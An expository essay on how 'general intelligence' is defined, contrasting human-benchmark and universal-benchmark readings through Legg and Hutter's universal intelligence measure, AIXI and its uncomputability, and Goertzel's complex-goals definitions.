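# Defining General Intelligence: Human Goals in Human Environments, or All Achievable Goals in All Environments

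## The two readings and the definitions people have given

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, rather than at a single task such as chess. The phrase comes from psychology. People who score well on one sort of mental test tend to score well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called this pattern the g factor, short for "general intelligence". In the early 2000s a small group of computer scientists applied the phrase to machines, and "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is now the stated aim of several of the largest AI companies.

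"General intelligence" has two meanings, and people often switch between them without noticing. In the first, a system is generally intelligent if it can do what people can do in the settings people live in. In the second, generality covers every goal and every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and humans are one point on a very long scale. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, gives a definition that can express either meaning, depending on how one fills in its details.

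### Agents, environments, goals and rewards

Both meanings use the same few terms, which can be introduced with a coin game from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, a player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A right guess wins both coins, a wrong guess wins nothing, and then the next round begins.

The player is the *agent*, which means anything that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions. The coins, the person tossing them and the payout rule together make up the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. Each guess is an action, the way the coins land is an observation, and the dollar (or the lack of one) is the *reward*. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average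 of 50 cents a round, against 25 cents for always guessing "none" or always guessing "two". If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 percent of the time, and most people would call it intelligent for a player to notice this and switch to "two".

A *goal* is a rule that scores a history of actions and observations. In the coin game, the score is total winnings. Legg and Hutter want their definition to cover agents without language, so they convey the goal through rewards instead of words, much as people train dogs with treats. The goal is therefore part of the environment in their framework, and changing the payout rule creates a new environment with a new goal. So when they refer to all environments, they also include all the goals that rewards can express.

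A chess program, a dog and a person pressing buttons all qualify as agents, regardless of how they work inside. The disagreement over general intelligence is about which environments and goals should count.

### General over what?

Under the *human-benchmark reading*, general intelligence means achieving the goals humans can achieve, in the environments humans act in. Under the *universal-benchmark reading*, it means achieving goals across all computable environments, with no special place for humans.

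The AI researcher Pei Wang has a slightly longer list. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, separates four things people take the "general" in AGI to mean:

- The system can solve all problems. Wang calls this naive and says that no AGI researcher has proposed it, though critics like to attack it.
- It can solve all the problems humans can solve. This is intuitive and popular, and critics call it anthropocentric.
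- It can solve all computable problems. This is exact, and critics call it unrealistic, since the theoretical agent that does best by this standard, Hutter's AIXI, is itself impossible to compute.
- It can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. Wang's examples are models like NARS, a reasoning system, and the complaint here is vagueness.

The two readings are the human-solvable and computable answers. The definition of general intelligence as trying to solve whatever one can represent fits neither well, because it sets no human standard and requires no particular level of success. It shows that some researchers care more about how a system approaches a problem than about how many problems it solves.

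Each reading also leaves a choice open. A universal definition needs a *weighting* that sets how much each environment counts, because there are infinitely many computable environments and nobody can average over them equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. A human definition has to choose which humans to use as the standard. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), use the cognitive abilities of well-educated individuals and leave out physical skills. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), use the median human on most cognitive tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and fails as a definition, because people differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. This does show that a human definition must name the population and the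 tasks, but it seems too strong as an objection to using the phrase at all, since one can always name them, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

### Seventy-one definitions

Legg and Hutter read other people's definitions of intelligence before they wrote down any mathematics. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains 71 entries, gathered over several years: 18 from reference works and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They traced dictionary entries to the dictionary that first printed them and, where they could, credited encyclopedia definitions to individual psychologists. The list includes Goertzel, with "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Legg and Hutter themselves.

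They found three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions is decent evidence that people in different fields, over about a century, have thought of intelligence as successful adaptation. Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of adapting to circumstances, and David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard, wrote of dealing effectively with the environment. But the collection is not a systematic survey, because Legg and Hutter had no rule for what to include and do not count how many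 entries show each feature. Sixteen of the 18 collective definitions come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar reference works, which borrow from one another. Legg and Hutter took nine of the 35 psychologists' definitions from a single book, Robert Sternberg's *Handbook of Intelligence*.

Some definitions also fit the pattern poorly. Lewis Terman, who brought Binet's test to America, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, without mentioning goals or environments. Others list faculties such as memory, imagination and judgement. Legg and Hutter reply in *Universal Intelligence* that these faculties are implicit in their definition, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. They treat intelligence as the *effect* of having the right capacities, whatever those are. This is a fair reply, but it is also an interpretation that Terman might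 have rejected.

The definitions in the collection disagree about scope. Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities needed for survival and advancement "within a particular culture". Howard Gardner required that the problems solved or products made be valued in some culture, and Sternberg tied success to a person's own sociocultural context. But Dean Simonton wrote of thriving in "any given environment", and the AI researcher David Fogel of meeting goals in "a range of environments". None of the 71 definitions mentions all computable environments. Legg and Hutter move from "a wide range" to "all that are computable" afterwards, on mathematical grounds, so a reader could accept their informal definition word for word and still hold the human-benchmark reading.

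They acknowledge that it is hard to argue for one definition as objectively correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives a reason from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap argued that when scholars replace a loose everyday concept with a precise one, it makes little sense to ask whether the replacement is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory. He had four tests for this: closeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. The human-benchmark reading is closer to ordinary use, while the universal-benchmark reading is more exact.

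Carnap's own example was probability. Scholars had long argued over what the word meant, and Carnap concluded that they were using it for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. He thought no broader concept covered both. "General intelligence" looks like a similar case. If it is, much of the argument over the correct definition has no answer, and it makes sense for writers to specify which meaning they intend each time they use the term.

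### Two axes and four scopes

More recently, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) tries to sort the definitions by placing each one on two axes. One of its four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who holds that human intelligence is itself specialized.

The capability axis runs from *learning* to do tasks to already being able to *do* them. An older version of this question is whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Legg and Hutter's view is near the learning end. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, and that solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers, so intelligence must lie in learning as quickly as the problem allows.

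The scope axis has four values: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Here is where five well-known definitions and the one Goldfeder and colleagues propose fall on this axis.

**Nilsson.** Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". His definition is about being able to do anything important that humans can do, and it treats a task as important if people are paid to do it. He did not use the term AGI.

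OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the same scope as Nilsson's. It is stricter in requiring systems to outperform people rather than match them, but more lenient in requiring this for only most of the work.

**Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". His definition is about what a system can do. It covers human tasks except physical ones, and a task counts even if nobody would pay for it.

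**Legg and Hutter's** definition covers all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues place it towards the doing end, saying that it stresses ability over adaptability. This seems inconsistent with how the measure works, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and rewards count from its first action. Over a large range of environments, an agent can therefore only score well by learning fast.

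Goertzel's definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", mentions neither humans nor learning. Taken at face value, it belongs with the definitions based on doing, and it covers any goals and environments that are complex enough. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats it as the pragmatic, real-world alternative to Hutter's all-encompassing theory. Legg and Hutter, however, thought it broadly compatible with their own view, because Goertzel had claimed that a system he was building would, with enough resources, do arbitrarily well by the ordering their measure came from. Both interpretations are possible because the definition does not specify which complex goals matter most. Goertzel's later mathematical version specifies this with a weighting.

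| Definition | Learning or doing | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Doing | Anything important that humans can do |
| OpenAI Charter | Doing, better than humans | Anything important that humans can do (most of it) |
| Hassabis | Doing | Anything humans can do, if cognitive |
| Legg and Hutter | Doing that requires fast learning | Anything computable |
| Goertzel | Doing | Anything complex; narrower if the weighting favours some goals |
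| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning | Anything important, human or not |

The last row is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined and say that economic value or social agreement might be used to decide what counts. They need some such limit because the definition would otherwise cover endless pointless tasks.

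Their scheme is more helpful than the verdicts they draw from it. They call nearly every existing definition infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They call the human-centred ones "inconsistent" because something limited to human tasks is not truly general, but this objection assumes the universal-benchmark reading. Someone who uses "general" to mean "as broad as a person" is not being inconsistent. The verdicts are also a little unreliable, since the Charter's sentence appears twice in their table, once credited to a different source, and fails for a different reason each time.

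Definitions of general intelligence now usually limit its scope to what humans do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify AI agents, describes a five-level scale of generality by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. An agent at the top level, "fully general", can carry out all human cognitive tasks. On the universal-benchmark reading, one would expect the scale to extend beyond those tasks.

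### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks, but few people picked it up. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the term came up again around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better.

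The term appealed partly because it echoed the g factor. The main alternative, "strong AI", already had another meaning in philosophy, where it concerned whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel doubted the word "general" from early on, because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Every real system is better at some problems than at others. Goertzel wanted a word for having *more* generality, which is a matter of degree.

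The book came out in the middle of the decade, a workshop in 2006 drew about 40 researchers, and a yearly conference began in 2008. By Wang's account, these people never agreed on what AGI was. They were all dissatisfied that mainstream AI had turned to narrow problems, and the "G" marked a return to the field's original aim. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". The pioneers also expected machines to go straight past the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point" in the same article.

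Companies then took up the term. OpenAI's 2018 Charter tied it to paid work. The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* explains it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the reference to the economy and sets the standard as intelligence in general rather than most work. Wang writes that after ChatGPT, many people came to treat AGI and large language models as the same thing, unaware that the term had meant anything else.

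By 2026 people were using the term "AGI" in several different ways. In April OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of the company's principles (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026). The German technology site heise online summed it up as "Less AGI, more power question" (*OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). In September, Musser reports, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new Astra model. Musser thinks AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

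Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks much of the confusion comes from conflating how general a system is with how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that basis, he dates AGI to the moment machines began to have language. In his account, many people who say "AGI" today mean *superintelligence*, a system well beyond human ability. The distinction is sound, but anyone who calls an early language model general still has to specify the range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas's answer is the open-ended set of things a person could ask it to do, which defines that range in human terms.

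### Why the scope matters

Forecasts can vary greatly with the definition used, even among people who all take humans as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 69-year gap came from the wording of the target. The dates themselves are of little use now, because AI has since advanced much faster than such surveys predicted. The report adds that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about timelines, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still differ widely.

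The human-benchmark reading sets a threshold that a system can cross, while the universal-benchmark reading places systems on a scale. Legg and Hutter's measure, usually called *universal intelligence* or the Legg-Hutter score, is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so every machine that anyone builds will score lower.

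Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use both readings in a single framework. They place AGI, a name Legg suggested, on the universal scale. In their usage, an AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is well above that level and must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is higher still, so a system could qualify as an AGI and have most of the scale above it.

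They also anticipate the objection that "all computable tasks" is too broad to be a sensible measure. They write that one could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest, either with a hard cut-off or by giving such tasks more weight. A hard cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Weighting is similar to Goertzel's proposal, and it makes the choice between the two readings a matter of degree.

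A typical adult passes the human-benchmark test more or less by definition, but the same adult's Legg-Hutter score is unknown. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, where the pattern is easy to spot. They were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain is set up to process input from human eyes, ears and skin, which a randomly chosen computable environment doesn't provide. They wrote that a person's score might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and that it would take experiments to find out.

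## The mathematical case for measuring over all environments

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula one phrase at a time. The phrase "a wide range of environments" was the hardest to make exact, and it is also where the two readings differ.

### From the informal definition to a formula

The agent and the environment take turns indefinitely, producing a growing history of observations, rewards and actions. Both are rules that give probabilities for what comes next after any history. The agent, written π, gives the probability of each action, and the environment, written μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward. In the coin game with fair coins, μ gives a probability of one half to a win after the guess "one" and one quarter after "none" or "two". The agent π might be "always guess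 one", or a rule that counts heads and changes its guess if the coins look bent.

Achieving goals then means collecting reward, but the right period to count over isn't obvious. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 every round, while another spends 80 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the experimenter has 36. The experimenter catches up at round 640 and leads after that. Researchers usually handle this with a discount rate, which makes each later reward count for a little less. But the discount rate also limits how far ahead an agent has reason to look (about 20 rounds at a rate of 0.95), and for any limit, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, without a setting that users could choose differently.

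Their solution is to admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's performance in an environment, written V, is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1. The original coin game doesn't qualify, because a lucky player could keep winning dollars forever, but it would if the prize were 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the next, and so on. In that version, always guessing "one" has a V of 1/2 and always guessing "none" has a V of 1/4. Each environment therefore has its own weighting of early and late rewards.

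This limit looks odd if the environment is the whole universe, since nothing in the universe seems to limit rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents. A reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain of touching something hot, and strictly it belongs to a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They treat this system as part of the environment for simplicity. They don't make it part of the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, much as people can with drugs.

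Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They considered allowing any probability rule, but most such rules have no finite description and little structure for an agent to learn. The computable set still has no upper limit on complexity, and it includes random environments such as the tosses of a fair coin, because a very short program can state that each side has a chance of one half even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter also point out that no law in standard physics, including quantum theory, is uncomputable in this sense.

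That is a good reason to think the set includes the real world, but it doesn't justify counting the other environments in the set. They count those because they want the definition to be as broad as possible.

### Why simple environments count more

Equal weights can't work with infinitely many environments, because they would add up to infinity if positive and to nothing if zero. Legg and Hutter set the weights by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the full list of tosses can produce it.

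An environment with complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of 1/1,048,576. It therefore takes 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs to equal the weight of one with a 10-bit program.

Halving the weight for each extra bit isn't enough to make the total finite. If every string of bits were a valid program, the 1,024 strings of length ten would together weigh 1, and so would the strings of every other length. The definition therefore uses a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, which is its weight. No two programs can come up in the same run of tosses, so the weights are probabilities of mutually exclusive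 events and can't add up to more than 1.

Many other weightings would also give a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments will fit what it has observed so far. Legg and Hutter compare this to a common intelligence-test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Test-setters mark 10 as correct, which suggests that people already treat the preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. If so, a measure of intelligence should reward this preference.

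It should do so only on average, because the razor can fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player gets a note only by answering "Yes". By the 13th note any sensible player is answering "Yes", but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

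*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the definition. The justification does seem incomplete, because the razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more than success in complicated ones. One could equally favour environments that are common, or those that somebody cares about.

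The weighting also strongly affects what the score measures. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, criticises the score for favouring agents that do well in simple environments. It notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. The exact cut-off depends on the programming language, but because the weights have a finite sum, some finite number of environments must account for nearly all of any agent's score. So although the universal-benchmark reading includes every computable environment, nearly all of them have almost no effect on the result.

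The weights can also be adjusted. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, mention that complexity could be measured relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. An environment that is easy to describe to someone who has read an encyclopedia would then count for more. This would give more weight to the human world without changing the rest of the formula.

### The formula

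Putting the parts together gives the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score, and π is the agent that receives it.
- Σ means "add up over every environment μ" in the set of computable environments whose rewards total at most 1.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ, which halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

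An agent that can expect half the available reward in an environment with a 10-bit program adds 1/2,048 to its score. The weights add up to at most 1 and V is never above 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier version of the work, also interprets the sum as the agent's expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the others. In this mixture, an environment is chosen at random, with the weights as probabilities, and the agent isn't told which one it is in.

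### Why they refused a human standard

Legg and Hutter chose not to test machines on what people can do, though that would have been simpler. One reason they give is that an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and they wanted an absolute number. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes as technology advances, so a machine's rank would keep changing even if the machine stayed the same.

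Human intelligence tests also rely on the test-taker being human. A person who does well on number series is usually good at many other things, but a computer with only special-purpose routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ while being "next to useless" at anything else. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, rewards machines for faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. In one contest, a judge mistook a human for a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

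Animals raise a similar difficulty. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, and a human tester may not think of using smell. More generally, whoever picks the tasks for a test has to decide which abilities matter, and the decision reflects their culture. Legg and Hutter thought computation was a more neutral basis, because every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. (The weights do still depend on which programming language one uses to measure program length.)

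These are good reasons not to trust a machine's score on an IQ test, but weaker reasons to count every computable environment. Someone who agrees that human tests transfer badly to machines may still want to measure how well machines do the things people care about, using tests designed for machines.

### From a random agent to a forward-looking one

Legg and Hutter check informally, without calculating any scores, whether their formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. They write that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

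The next agent keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions for each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It beats the random agent in almost every environment that has some structure. But it fails in a game that gives a reward only when the player alternates between "up" and "down", because it ignores its previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can solve this game.

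Even that agent does badly at a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 16 times as much as resting. The agent considers only the next reward, so it mostly rests. An agent that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb.

This mostly matches what people would expect, though these are easy cases. A bigger table takes longer to fill, and Legg and Hutter don't work out how much reward an agent loses by learning more slowly. They also say it is usually hard to prove which of the more complex agents scores higher.

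Deep Blue is the most revealing case for choosing between the readings. The table-keeping agent ranks above Deep Blue, a world-class chess player, because it picks up trivial patterns in many simple environments, even though it can't do anything a person would pay for. That ranking is right if only generality matters. Under the human-benchmark reading, it is much less clear that the table-keeping agent should rank higher.

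### AIXI

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, was defined before the score was. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains it by starting with an agent that knows its environment's exact probabilities. This agent lists every action it could take now, every observation and reward that might follow, every action it could take after that, and so on to the end of its life, then takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward. AIXI doesn't know the true probabilities, so it does the same calculation using the weighted mixture of all computable environments instead.

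In each round, AIXI does the following:

1. It compares every computable environment with the history so far, and lowers the weight of those that predicted the history badly.
2. For each action it could take, it works out the expected future reward, averaging over all environments by their current weights.
3. It takes the action with the highest result.

In the coin game, AIXI would start with both fair and bent coins among its hypotheses. A long run of double heads would shift weight towards the bent coins until "two" became the better guess. AIXI also experiments without needing a special instruction. Genewein and colleagues explain that learning more about the environment leads to more reward later, so useful experiments already score well in AIXI's calculation, and it stops experimenting once it is sure enough.

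AIXI has the top score almost by definition, because the score is expected reward in the mixture and AIXI always acts to maximize it. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but not on the weighted average. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a method for training language models rather than with a trained model. A trained model has already seen an enormous amount of data, so the fair comparison would be with an AIXI that had seen the same data.

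Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI converges to the best possible behaviour in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI isn't guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment, though researchers had hoped it was. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices of weights prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, although adding more exploration can fix the problem. AIXI would still have the highest score with those weights, because the score uses the same ones. A top score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will eventually do well everywhere.

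### Why nobody can compute either one

One obstacle to calculating the score is Kolmogorov complexity. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one would have to run every shorter program and check that none produces the same output. Some of these programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. A program that has been running for a year might still finish tomorrow with the right output. Another obstacle is that the score requires adding up an agent's results in infinitely many environments.

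*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI. If someone had such a program, they could write an environment that contains a copy of it and uses it to compute AIXI's next action. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent takes that action. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives the full reward in every later round.

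This environment is computable, so it has some weight among AIXI's hypotheses, and every round without a reward fits it perfectly. Over time, AIXI comes to expect almost no reward from carrying on as before. The expected reward from doing something different is at least the weight of this environment, so AIXI should switch. But the environment never rewards the action AIXI actually takes, so AIXI never gets the reward, even though it should by now be choosing the action that earns it. This contradiction means that the program can't exist.

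A program can approximate some uncomputable things by repeatedly revising a provisional answer, which eventually gets close to correct, though nobody can tell when. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI as originally defined can't be approximated even in this way, partly because it must determine whether two actions are *exactly* equally good. An agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best can be approximated, if we also change how it values future rewards.

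Hutter also describes a version that limits program length and computing time per round. By his ordering, it ranks above every other agent within the same limits. Its running time doubles with each extra bit of allowed program length, so with a limit of 100 bits it would need roughly 10³⁰ times as long as a single program is allowed. Later researchers have built rougher approximations that can run in practice.

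AIXI considers all computable environments, but it is itself uncomputable, so this very large set excludes any environment that contains it. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, AIXI can't model itself as part of its surroundings or model an environment that contains another AIXI, though recent work has extended the theory to cover both cases.

### Objections and replies

A natural complaint is that the definition is circular. Hutter designed AIXI, then built an ordering of agents around it, and the score based on that ordering ranks AIXI highest. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this history but don't discuss whether it makes the definition circular. They do answer two related complaints they heard at conferences. Some people said that an equation obviously can't define intelligence, but none of them could say what was wrong with this one. Others said that the work only restated reinforcement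 learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards.

Their main reply is that they started from experts' informal definitions and formalized them piece by piece, so the formula's meaning comes from those definitions. This is also a fair answer to the charge of circularity, because the argument doesn't depend on AIXI. But it means that AIXI's top score is no evidence for the formal definition. The informal definitions also don't require including all computable environments or using these particular weights.

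Another objection is that the definition can't be used because it can't be computed. Legg and Hutter answer with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, but no one can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests of it. For intelligence, they suggest testing agents on a large sample of computer-generated environments, with a computable measure of complexity in place of K.

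The analogy works as a defence of having an ideal, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two real systems is more intelligent. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the definition can't evaluate real agents directly. Some critics also took the "no free lunch" theorem to rule out universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply briefly that the theorem assumes equal weights for all environments, while their measure uses unequal ones.

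Critics also say that the score leaves out consciousness and understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Both examples seem to show intelligent behaviour without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that the score already reflects understanding if it improves an agent's performance in some well-defined environment, and that understanding with no measurable effect is irrelevant to their goal of building powerful and flexible machines. They would give even the table a high score if it could succeed across a huge range of environments.

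This reply mostly restates what Legg and Hutter set out to measure, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks that understanding is part of what "intelligence" means. But the objection gives no reason to prefer the human-benchmark reading, because most definitions of that kind are also based only on performance. Hassabis's definition, for example, would count a giant lookup table as generally intelligent if it could do every cognitive task humans can.

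## Goertzel's definition: complex goals in complex environments

Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the weight of every environment in advance. Ben Goertzel's measure keeps most of their mathematics but leaves the weights open, so it can express the human-benchmark reading, the universal one or anything in between. Goertzel's underlying idea is older than their formula and began as an attempt to avoid a human standard.

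### From unpredictable conditions to complex goals

Goertzel's book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) set out to define intelligence without referring to any particular culture or species. Its introduction describes intelligence as the ability to "optimize complex functions of unpredictable environments". Goertzel took the idea of unpredictability from a 1975 book about robots, in which Winkless and Browning called intelligence "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions".

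Goertzel liked this because it explained why the chess programs of the time didn't seem intelligent. A chessboard has a few kinds of pieces that move in fixed ways, while a rat in the streets of New York has to deal with a situation that keeps changing, which no machine could do in 1993. But Goertzel also saw that unpredictability is relative, since our world might look as predictable to a creature that could live in 77 dimensions as chess looks to us.

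*Structure of Intelligence* formalizes this idea with a function, A, that scores how appropriate an agent's state is in each situation. The function might represent survival or power. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it can maximize A in a large share of unpredictable environments. But some functions are trivial to maximize. If every action gets the same score, a stone does as well as a person. The definition therefore multiplies the agent's success at maximizing A by the amount of computation needed to maximize it, and takes the largest result over all possible functions.

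Because the 1993 definition takes the largest result, an agent gets credit only for its best goal. It has to achieve that goal in many environments, but it could fail at every other goal and still score well. The definition therefore requires generality across environments but not goals. Goertzel's later versions fix this by averaging. He also admitted that he saw no way to estimate any real system's intelligence by the 1993 definition.

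Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, restates the 1993 idea in its familiar wording, as the ability "to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". All else equal, an agent is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve are more complex in total, or if it can achieve them in more complex environments. Goertzel was unsure how much mathematics would add to this. He wrote that formalizing it required a number of arbitrary decisions, and that nobody had yet used the formal versions to calculate or prove anything.

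### What "complex" means

By "complex", Goertzel means rich in patterns, and a pattern in a thing is a simpler way to produce it. *Structure of Intelligence* gives the example of this string of 25 digits:

1000110001100011000110001

Replacing each 1 in 11111 with 10001 produces the 25-symbol string 1000110001100011000110001. By the book's count, the replacement rule takes 11 symbols to write and the starting string takes 5, for a total of 16. Because 16 is less than 25, the rule and the starting string together are a pattern in the longer string. The pattern's *intensity* is the share of the length that it saves, here 9/25, or 36 percent. If each of the five replacements also counts as a unit of work, the total rises to 21 and the intensity falls to 16 percent.

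A thing's complexity is then roughly the total amount of pattern in it. This is very different from Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is high for a long record of coin tosses even though the record almost certainly contains very little pattern. Goertzel thought "lack of structure" would be a better name for what K measures. A trillion zeros have little complexity in either sense. A city would count as very complex, because it has patterns in its traffic, prices, families and weather, and further patterns connecting them.

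An agent that could win only trivial games might do quite well on the Legg-Hutter score, but it would do badly by Goertzel's informal definition, under which achieving more complex goals in more complex environments counts for more.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

Goertzel returned to the mathematics after Legg and Hutter published theirs. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he wanted a measure that better matched the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are general to some degree but also specialized for particular goals and environments. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a review of several decades of his work, restates the 2010 measures.

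Goertzel's main change to Legg and Hutter's definition is to separate goals from environments. For Legg and Hutter, a new goal means a new environment. In Goertzel's framework, a goal is a function that turns a history into rewards, and the agent receives the goal as an extra input. A tester could ask an agent to file the papers in an office or to find a missing invoice there, and the environment would be the same in both cases.

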